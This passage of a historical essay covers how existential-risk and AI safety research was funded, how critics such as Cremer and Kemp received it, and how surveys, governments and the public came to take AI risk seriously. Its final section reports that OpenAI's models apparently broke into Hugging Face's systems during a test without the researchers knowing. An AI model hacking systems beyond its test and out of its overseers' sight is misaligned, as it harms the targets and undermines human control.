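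The researchers have a reasonable defence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, because overworked reviewers have started to hand the job to ChatGPT. A new result posted on LessWrong or its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, may get a detailed technical discussion within days. Academic departments can be insular too. Sandberg says Oxford's insistence on conventional academic careers practically prevented FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

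But the need for speed explains only part of the behaviour. All kinds of machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before review, so a safety researcher could release a result at once and still submit it to a conference. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for not doing so. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were busy, and that nobody wanted to write them.

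## Who paid, and did the money shape the research?

Technology entrepreneurs and funders with ties to effective altruism gave most of the large sums that went to the university centres and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). General foundations and public research councils gave much less, though foundations paid for CSER's first research team and for CFI. Some researchers came to think that the main donors' money favoured one set of ideas and that colleagues were afraid to criticise it.

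### Four kinds of funder

Individual donors could act fastest. Jaan Tallinn's seed gift kept CSER going while public funders were turning it down, and Elon Musk's $10 million let FLI open a grants programme within a year of FLI's launch. Both men were already close to the people they funded, Tallinn as a founder of CSER and Musk as an adviser to FLI. The biggest gift, to FLI in 2021, came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* puts it at around $500 million.

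Effective altruist funders employ staff to compare applicants. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set up to give away their fortune. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events posted on the web forum LessWrong, dates Open Philanthropy's renaming as Coefficient Giving to November 2025, when it also reorganised its grant-making into 13 funds open to other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller. An EA Forum entry lists $500,000 from it to FLI, compared with $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy.

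The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Leverhulme Trust support research on many subjects and had no stake in this one. Public research councils ask other academics to judge each proposal, so their grants were the hardest to win but also the best evidence that scholars outside the field thought a project worth doing.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Year | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
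| FLI | Vitalik Buterin | About $500 million | 2021 | No conditions | CryptoPotato |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown | Open Philanthropy | $55 million over five years | 2019 | Founding the centre | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 | Expansion into several subjects | Sandberg |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | 10 million, presumably pounds | By 2016 | Founding the centre | Sandberg |
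| FLI | Elon Musk | $10 million | 2015 | Grants for AI research | CSER |
| CHAI | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million | 2016 | Founding the centre | *A Genealogy of AI Safety* |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2.7 million | 2015 | Managing extreme technological risk | The foundation |
| FHI | European Research Council | €2 million | After 2014 | Decisions under extreme uncertainty | Sandberg |

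CSET, a policy centre in Washington, studies security and new technology rather than human extinction, but its grant was larger than all the other university grants in the table combined. A list of large grants leaves out small ones and the universities' own contributions, so readers can't use it to calculate one funder's share of a centre's income. FLI publishes its total income for each year, so readers can calculate a funder's share of that.

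### The Buterin gift

Buterin gave FLI half a billion dollars, more than he had intended. The makers of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that started as a joke, had sent him half of all their coins to publicise it, and the coins' value on paper soon passed $1 billion. He expected the price to collapse, so he hurriedly swapped some of the coins for Ethereum's own currency, which he gave to various causes, and split the rest between an Indian medical relief fund and FLI. He didn't think anyone could sell that many coins at a good price because so few people were trading them, but FLI did.

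InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts FLI's revenue at $482,479 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021. FLI barely needed other donors in 2022, when it received $21,898 in donations and granted $372.7 million to other charities, according to its *2023 financial statement*. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* shows donations recovering to $4.9 million in 2023 and $21.1 million in 2024, and its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* puts them at $45.2 million in 2025. From 2020 to 2025 FLI took in about $626 million, roughly four-fifths of it from Buterin's gift. His share would be higher if any of the later donations came from money FLI had granted in 2022.

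The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls the gift "unconditional" on its *Finances* page and says that part of it serves as an endowment, which helps guarantee FLI's independence. FLI itself can hold little of that endowment, because its net assets at the end of 2025 were $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending. It still depended on the closely linked Lightcone Foundation for its income.

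In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. He had liked its plans in 2021, which covered biological and nuclear risks as well as AI, but thought it had since turned to cultural and political campaigning. By his account, FLI said it had changed because companies were now close to building very capable AI and it had to counter their spending on lobbying. Buterin feared that such well-funded campaigns could lead to solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", such as governments banning open-source AI or putting one approved company in charge. He preferred to pay for defensive technology, and had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems.

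Musk had at least fixed how fast FLI could spend his money, but Buterin set no conditions and had no say when he later disagreed. Buterin's gift greatly affected what FLI could do, though FLI's directors decided how to use it.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

By 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks, according to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). AI received 59% of the $332 million total, although the paper notes that some of those grants had nothing to do with existential risk. The total was less than FLI paid out in 2022 alone.

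A funder can influence which topics a field studies by paying for more of the people who already work on the topics it prefers. FHI, for example, had turned to AI before Open Philanthropy's large grants arrived, so the money did not cause the turn, but it paid for the growth that followed, including the AI governance team.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that funding for AI governance generally rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications on the subject. This timing is consistent with funders helping to create the topic. By contrast, the dataset includes only about $1 million in grants for interpretability research, yet papers in the field's core areas increased from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Some of the money behind those papers is missing from the dataset because researchers employed by AI companies don't need grants. Its author acknowledges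 that the dataset is also much more detailed for recent years than for early ones.

Another topic, agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoners), shrank and lost its appeal to donors once researchers could test ideas on large language models. Spending alone does not show whether donors neglected a promising subject or made a sensible decision about which work was likely to be useful.

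Funders also choose people. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI for general support. The recipient of a general support grant decides what to study, so the funder's main decision is whom to fund. In a small field, the people who make such decisions often know the candidates well. Daniel Dewey, for instance, had worked at FHI and helped to run the FLI programme that he later assessed for Open Philanthropy. Few people had the knowledge to do either job. Still, a researcher with an unfamiliar approach had to convince a group of people who already agreed with one another.

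Money can also discourage criticism without the funder doing anything. Someone who needs a grant next year may keep quiet because they guess that the funder would take offence. That guess may be wrong, but nobody finds out unless someone voices the criticism.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They thought the study of human extinction "vital" and wanted to improve it. They criticised what they called the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. Total utilitarians hold that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live.

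Cremer and Kemp begin with Bostrom's definitions. In a 2013 paper, he classed any failure to reach or keep "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. The definition therefore covers both human extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would see these outcomes as morally equivalent. Two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad, but someone who measures outcomes by the total value of the future will think that both lose most of what matters.

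By a low estimate, 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity never leaves the Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save an expected 10 million lives, which outweighs saving a million living people for certain. Bostrom's highest figure, for happy simulated minds across the universe, is a 1 followed by 58 zeros. Cremer and Kemp worry that the same reasoning could justify dangerous emergency measures in the name of preventing extinction.

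Cremer and Kemp also argue that very few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. Of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to researchers relying on one such view alone when the subject affects everybody and nobody knows which moral theory is right. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes might happen from the question of how bad extinction would be, borrow methods from established risk assessment, and give the public a say in policy through deliberation.

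Citation counts are some evidence that this approach was dominant. Cremer and Kemp found that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the newer paper had been out for only about three years, but nobody had yet replaced Bostrom's definition. They also describe the approach as an "ideal type", so no author has to hold every part of it. That makes the charge hard to disprove, because anyone they criticise can point to a belief they don't share without refuting it.

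The paper contains less evidence about money than about ideas. It lists the main donors in a footnote and notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in terms that strongly echoed the approach. The donors did not invent the main ideas, which Bostrom had set out by 2003, well before any of them paid for a centre. But they might still have helped one school of thought outgrow its rivals, just by funding jobs for more of its members. Testing this would require a list of applicants whom funders turned down and some measure of what each believed.

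Cremer's account of how colleagues received the paper also attracted attention. More than 20 people reviewed drafts before version 28 was published, and about half were chosen because they were likely to disagree. Many gave careful and useful comments. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, and some tried to prevent publication, which Cremer believed was mostly because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told them in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them grants from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other people thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

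Cremer said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, and she described no case of a funder punishing a critic, so her evidence is only about what researchers feared. It is second-hand and mostly anonymous, as such evidence nearly always is, because people who are afraid to criticise in public rarely say so in public. The hostile reviews do not prove that money caused the hostility. People also defend ideas because they believe them, and Cremer found that reviewers' identification with effective altruism was the best predictor of a hostile reaction.

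William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that it pained him to hear that people had discouraged the pair from publishing. He had only skimmed the paper, but he offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and asked people to suggest candidates. The offer is good evidence that at least one influential figure did not want to silence critics. But it could not fully answer Cremer's complaint, because critics who accepted would still depend on money from the people they were criticizing. She wanted to break up the big funders, open their decisions to scrutiny and protect whistleblowers.

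### How the AI safety community produces knowledge

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of how people in AI safety form and spread their ideas. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The announcement of an earlier talk on the work by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed was based, lists the four activities they examined:

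- **Online community-building.** Career advisers and web forums bring newcomers in and give them a common set of problems.
- **AI forecasting.** Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive.
- **AI safety research.** Researchers write papers on making advanced systems safe.
- **Prize competitions.** Sponsors offer money for work on problems they consider important.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another. They give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The same community has shaped the student's reading, priorities and career. People who followed this path now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence what others believe about AI.

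Donors matter at several of these points, since they pay for career advice and prizes as well as research. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth, and did not examine neighbouring ones such as AI ethics in the same way. Most academic fields have their own recruiters, meeting places and prizes. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, or how much of its culture would change if different people paid for it. People who share a culture can also produce sound research if somebody checks the results.

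Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for signs of such checking in a pilot sample of 10 alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers. The pilot gives some support to the worry that mistakes could spread through the field unchecked, but it cannot show that donors are to blame.

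### Other money, and critics on the payroll

CSER developed differently from FHI, which suggests that effective altruist money did not control the whole field. Templeton paid for the core of CSER's early team, and the centre became a base for the systems-oriented researchers, some of whom reject the aim of maximising future value. FHI received far more from Open Philanthropy and stayed closer to Bostrom's own interests. This difference is consistent with funders influencing the research, but the two centres also had different leaders, and Bostrom would probably have shaped FHI's research whoever paid for it.

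CSER also kept its independence while taking the main donors' money. It accepted support from Tallinn, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund while employing Kemp and S. J. Beard, whose history of the field, written with Émile Torres, openly criticises the transhumanist work. Cremer, another critic, was at FHI. Their careers rule out the strongest version of the charge, that nobody could work in these centres and publish criticism. It is still possible that some researchers held back criticism, because published work doesn't show how many people decided to say nothing.

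Other funders had preferences too, and researchers adapted to them, as FHI did when it took on work about human enhancement and insurance. Support from general foundations and public bodies therefore diversified the outside influence on the centres rather than removing it, though a centre with several funders takes less of a risk in disappointing one.

### The collapse of FTX

In 2022 the field briefly had another very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He funded effective altruist and longtermist causes through a new grant-maker, the FTX Future Fund. Between February and August it gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety, and perhaps $32 million, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. On the higher estimate, it was spending at a rate not far below that of Open Philanthropy, whose technical safety grants had peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. FTX went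 bankrupt that November, and the fund closed.

Recipients lost grants they were counting on, and some also had to repay money they had already received. Repayment was worse than an ordinary funding cut, because an organisation can plan for a grant to end but may have already spent last year's grant on salaries. Buterin's gift to FLI had also come from cryptocurrency, but FLI had sold the coins, so it did not depend on Buterin staying solvent. Less than a year before the collapse, Cremer had asked for more varied funding because she was worried about intellectual independence. The collapse showed that relying on a few donors was also a financial risk.

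Funding could change quickly, as it did for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave. In 2022 it received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy, less than a third of the two funders' combined total the year before. The drop may partly reflect what Redwood needed or asked for, but Redwood could also no longer turn to FTX, which had been a large donor.

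Funding for the field as a whole kept growing. The dataset's total for itemised grants and public programmes rose from about $242 million in 2022 and 2023 to about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, and governments supplied most of the increase. Five public sources, led by the British AI institute with $159 million, account for about 40% of all the money itemised in the dataset since 2005. These sums include the budgets of government bodies, so a university centre could not have applied for all of the money. Public funding also depends on political priorities. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States removed "safety" from its own institute's name.

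## Did the institutions change the field's standing?

Existential risk was a much more respectable subject in 2026 than in 2012, at least where AI was concerned. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the danger of human extinction from AI was once a marginal topic, but scientists and policymakers now debate it widely. It is harder to show that the institutions caused this change, because AI itself improved enormously over those years, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with an internet connection try a large language model.

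If an audience had already changed its mind by the summer of 2022, ChatGPT can't be the reason. Better evidence of the centres' influence would be a record of their staff advising a government, or a list of officials who had trained at one of them. The best evidence would be a comparison between AI researchers who went to FLI's meetings and similar researchers who didn't, with surveys from before and after, but nobody appears to have made one.

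### Academics

Sundaram and Mani searched two databases of academic publications for the field's two main terms, up to 2024. Scopus returned 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science returned 244 and 76. These counts include papers about "existential risks" to a particular industry, and they miss reports, forum posts and any paper that uses neither term. They are also not adjusted for the growth of academic publishing, which may account for part of the increase in papers over time.

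The steep increase began around 2010, five years after FHI opened and five years before CSER's first postdoctoral researcher started work, so CSER may have kept it going but can't have started it. The totals also don't separate papers by the centres' own staff from papers by people with no connection to any centre, and only the second kind would show that other academics had accepted the subject.

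Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the publications, and authors in Africa account for 1.1%. Sundaram and Mani know of no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on existential risk. This pattern fits the idea that institutions matter, since people mostly write about the subject where centres and donors support them. But the search covered only publications in English, which favours authors in the United States and Britain.

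Sundaram and Mani also describe a 2024 analysis by Jehn and colleagues, who grouped papers on existential risk by how much their reference lists overlapped. They found ten clusters, including climate change, pandemics and food security as well as AI and transhumanism. Researchers who cite much of the same work probably belong to a functioning specialism, but the clusters don't show what people outside the field think of it.

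Research on AI safety grew far more than these searches suggest. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 papers from only twelve conferences since 2020 as purely about safety, almost five times as many as the two Scopus searches found for all years together. The methods differ too much for the ratio to mean a great deal. But AI safety, the fastest-growing part of the subject, doesn't mention extinction in its name, and many who publish on it may never think about extinction. The safety papers made up about 3% of all papers at the twelve conferences, and the study left out work that had appeared only online without peer review.

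AI safety gained a place alongside AI ethics, but the two have not merged. Roytburg and Miller found that more than four-fifths of collaborations stayed within one group, and that the share rose to 90.7% when they left out the 400 best-connected authors. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. The separation is not complete, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had done some work on both sides. But a safety researcher could be respected at a large conference and still have little contact with the ethics researchers presenting there. The data begin in 2020, so they can't show whether the centres narrowed or widened this gap.

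### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the second and third. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Each survey went to researchers who had recently published at leading venues, and most questions stayed the same.

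| Survey taken | Respondents | Publication venues | Want AI safety research to have a higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 49% |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2 | 68% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 72% |

The last column is the best evidence that AI researchers changed their minds before ChatGPT. Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, and by only four more over the next two and a half years. Just 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. If both groups were random samples, the true rise was plausibly between about 10 and 28 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

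These were the years of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the Asilomar meeting and CHAI's first doctoral students, so the timing is consistent with the institutions having had an effect. But there are other possible explanations. AI improved rapidly between 2016 and 2022. The survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, so someone worried about biased hiring software could have wanted more of it without being concerned about extinction. Each survey also had different respondents, and newcomers to the field may have held different opinions from the start. The 2016 survey came after FLI's Puerto Rico conference and open letter, so it isn't a baseline from before FLI's work with AI researchers.

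One set of questions deals more directly with the centres' ideas. It summarises Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and respondents overall rated it more important than those in 2016 had. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many apparently accepted Russell's problem as a legitimate subject of study but still agreed with LeCun that it could wait.

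AI researchers became more supportive without becoming more frightened. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. A separate survey of similar researchers in 2019 had a median of 2%. The share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Opinion on the intelligence explosion hardly changed either. In 2016, half the respondents thought the argument for it was unlikely to be correct, and 29% thought it was likely to be correct. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being correct.

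In the fourth survey, the median answer to a more direct question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so an increase of a few percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

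The answers also depend on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2023 it asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment at any time, others about the same outcome through a failure to control AI, and others about the next hundred years. The share who put the probability at 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51%. It was highest for the question about a failure to control AI, even though the general question included every such failure and other causes. Respondents were evidently giving rough impressions, and AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

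Critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and about 10% of the 19,874 invited in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it can't rule out that some researchers stayed away for reasons related to their opinions, and Grace knows of a few who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different possibility, that such surveys attract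 too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

Other surveys suggest less acceptance. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In another study, superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace criticises for its 4% response rate. Even if the result is accurate, it doesn't show that the other researchers think extinction unlikely, because someone can think it 10% likely and still worry more about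 fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

In 2023, 55% of respondents also attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many AI researchers evidently wanted more safety research but doubted its most vocal advocates.

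### Governments

The clearest link between a centre and an intergovernmental body is CSER's work with the United Nations. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council published a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential". They worked on it with CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review to inform it. UN officials therefore thought the concept useful enough to ask Cambridge researchers to explain it. But a briefing note does not bind governments, and UNDRR was a more receptive audience than most ministries would have been, because its job is to think about disasters.

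Sundaram and Mani, who work at CSER, say that the Covid-19 pandemic and the war between Russia and Ukraine spurred on this interest in national and international discussions of risk. They do not claim that the centres created it. They also cite America's Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and new technology. That list closely resembles the centres' own research programmes. Congress passed the law in the year ChatGPT appeared, so lawmakers had probably begun work on it before the chatbot's release. But Sundaram and Mani find it unclear why those hazards were chosen, and they trace none of the choices to a particular centre.

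Two other links are easier to date. The group of British MPs and peers that Cambridge traced to a 2018 article existed well before ChatGPT. So did the safety language Russell argued for at the National Science Foundation. Both changes were small, and the academics involved in each are known.

The evidence is weaker for Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Huw Price wrote that the question of existential risk from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. He called these "surprising tables" but did not credit CSER with putting the question on any of them, though doing so would have helped his case for the centre.

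Britain set up its taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out and eleven years after CSER's founders announced their plan. If the centres' arguments had been enough to make the government act, it could have acted much sooner. The centres may have mattered by training people whom a government could hire when it suddenly needed advice. A list of the AI Safety Institute's first employees, with their previous jobs, would help test this. CSER's new master's degree could eventually provide better evidence, because the university can find out how many of its graduates became officials.

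Governments also turned to leading AI scientists. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews research on advanced AI and has the support of several governments. Its secretariat comes from the British AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, not from any of the centres that had worked on the subject since before 2017.

### The public

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was likely to advance beyond human control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. A single poll can show only how worried people were at the time, not when they became worried, as a poll repeated every year from 2012 would.

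Somebody who answers "somewhat likely" to a survey question may not have thought about it before or since. Even so, the result would have been hard to imagine when journalists illustrated CSER's launch with pictures from *Terminator* films. It also came nine months before the incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents did not create the majority.

The public does not seem to have learned its pessimism about AI from experts. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of American adults agreed. CSER's founders had hoped that respected scholars would make neglected risks respectable, but at least some of the public's worry probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from films, the news or people's own experience with AI.

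Audiences at public events are a poor guide to general opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% to a very similar question. People who attend events about human extinction are likely to be worried already, so a centre that judged its influence by its lecture audiences would greatly overestimate it.

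### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

ChatGPT and the rapid progress around it changed AI researchers' expectations far more than any conference or open letter had. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. It then moved to 2047 in little more than a year, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042.

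But researchers can expect human-level AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous, and fewer of them gave a high probability to an extremely bad outcome in 2023 than in 2022. The change in sample is unlikely to explain this drop, since respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Recent progress in AI explains the shorter timelines well, but it does not explain why support for safety research had already risen by 2022, unless the slower progress of earlier years was enough to raise it.

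In 2023 the field also gained its most authoritative advocates. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May and began warning publicly about AI. He and Bengio then signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes its central demand that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

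Hinton and Bengio had both signed FLI's open letter in 2015, but that letter did not mention extinction, so a signatory could have thought the idea absurd. The 2023 statement, which they also signed, explicitly called extinction a risk. Critics could no longer object that the people giving the warnings were physicists and entrepreneurs, and anyone who dismissed the subject as science fiction now had to explain why two of the scientists who had made modern AI possible disagreed.

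Bengio has said that he once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and now thinks it might take only a few years. On this account, progress in AI, rather than the centres, changed his mind. The centres may still have made his warning easier to give. By 2023 Bostrom, Russell and others had spent years working out how a machine might come to have dangerous goals, and Bengio could draw on that work. This influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because nobody knows how Hinton and Bengio would have expressed their fears without the earlier work.

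The warnings apparently had little immediate effect on other AI researchers. AI Impacts ran its third survey in October 2023, a few months after the statement, and found the smaller share of highly worried respondents already described. Governments responded faster, but Britain announced its taskforce before Hinton left Google, so his warnings can't have caused that decision, though they may have influenced how the taskforce developed. FLI's pause letter came about a month before the announcement, which left little time for a government to plan a new body in response.

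### *Nature* and Price

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called warnings about extinction "fearmongering narratives" and said they drew attention away from the real problems, like a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. About a week later, a *Washington Post* article on elite American universities quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

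Price replied with his argument about the harm of dismissing a real danger, and added that this puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set a warning aside. He thought the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss scientists such as Russell, who had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021 and was "a long way from the fringes". He also thought that no institution yet existed to judge these risks, so influential journals had to take some of the responsibility.

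Price was right that *Nature* had attacked people's motives without refuting their arguments. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. But he admitted that major figures were on both sides and that the journal had spoken to some of the critics, so its position had more expert support than his reply implied. He also expected sceptics to show that the risk is almost zero before anyone may stop discussing it, which hardly any sceptic could do, even one who was right.

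Much of the disagreement was about how to divide attention, which the burden of proof can't settle. *Nature* could accept that extinction deserved some study and still think it was getting too much attention. Price answered that people should study present and future risks together. He cited Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argue that decisions made now may limit later choices. For example, rules that force companies to let outsiders inspect their systems could help with both biased software and more dangerous machines.

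Later evidence gives Price's answer some support. In a late 2025 study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The five risks they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years included dangerous AI capabilities and weapons as well as false information and the concentration of power, so they did not divide the subject as *Nature* had. They also gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of a catastrophe, though the study's examples of catastrophes started at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those figures are far below extinction, and are a tenth of the deaths and a hundredth of the losses that Bostrom and Ćirković had suggested for a global catastrophe.

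The editorial also shows that the subject had become familiar without winning general agreement. In 2012 its supporters had feared that nobody respectable would discuss it. By 2023 the editors of *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, were complaining that respectable people gave it too much attention, and the journal published a letter in reply from Price and a colleague.

### The summer of 2026

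Becoming familiar did not guarantee the field lasting influence. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by the American news agency, says that the "doomers", people who predict catastrophe from AI, had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while most attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. Other developers soon reported similar incidents.

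In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that the argument had reached many people outside the field. Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano was part of the field's earlier network, having attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and won one of FLI's first grants.

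These warnings did not depend on a university's reputation, because several came from people who built or tested the systems. Those giving the warnings could also cite a recent example of AI systems doing serious harm that their makers had not intended, which CSER's founders could not. An attack on a company's computers is good evidence that developers can lose control of today's systems, but much weaker evidence about how likely a loss of control is to be permanent or worldwide.

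It is too early to say whether the summer changed the minds of AI researchers in general. The AI Impacts results published in September were already more than 18 months old. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a newer survey of 103 AI researchers, which the technology news site Cybernews conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century. That is no higher than the 51% in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, though the questions differed and the Cybernews sample was tiny.

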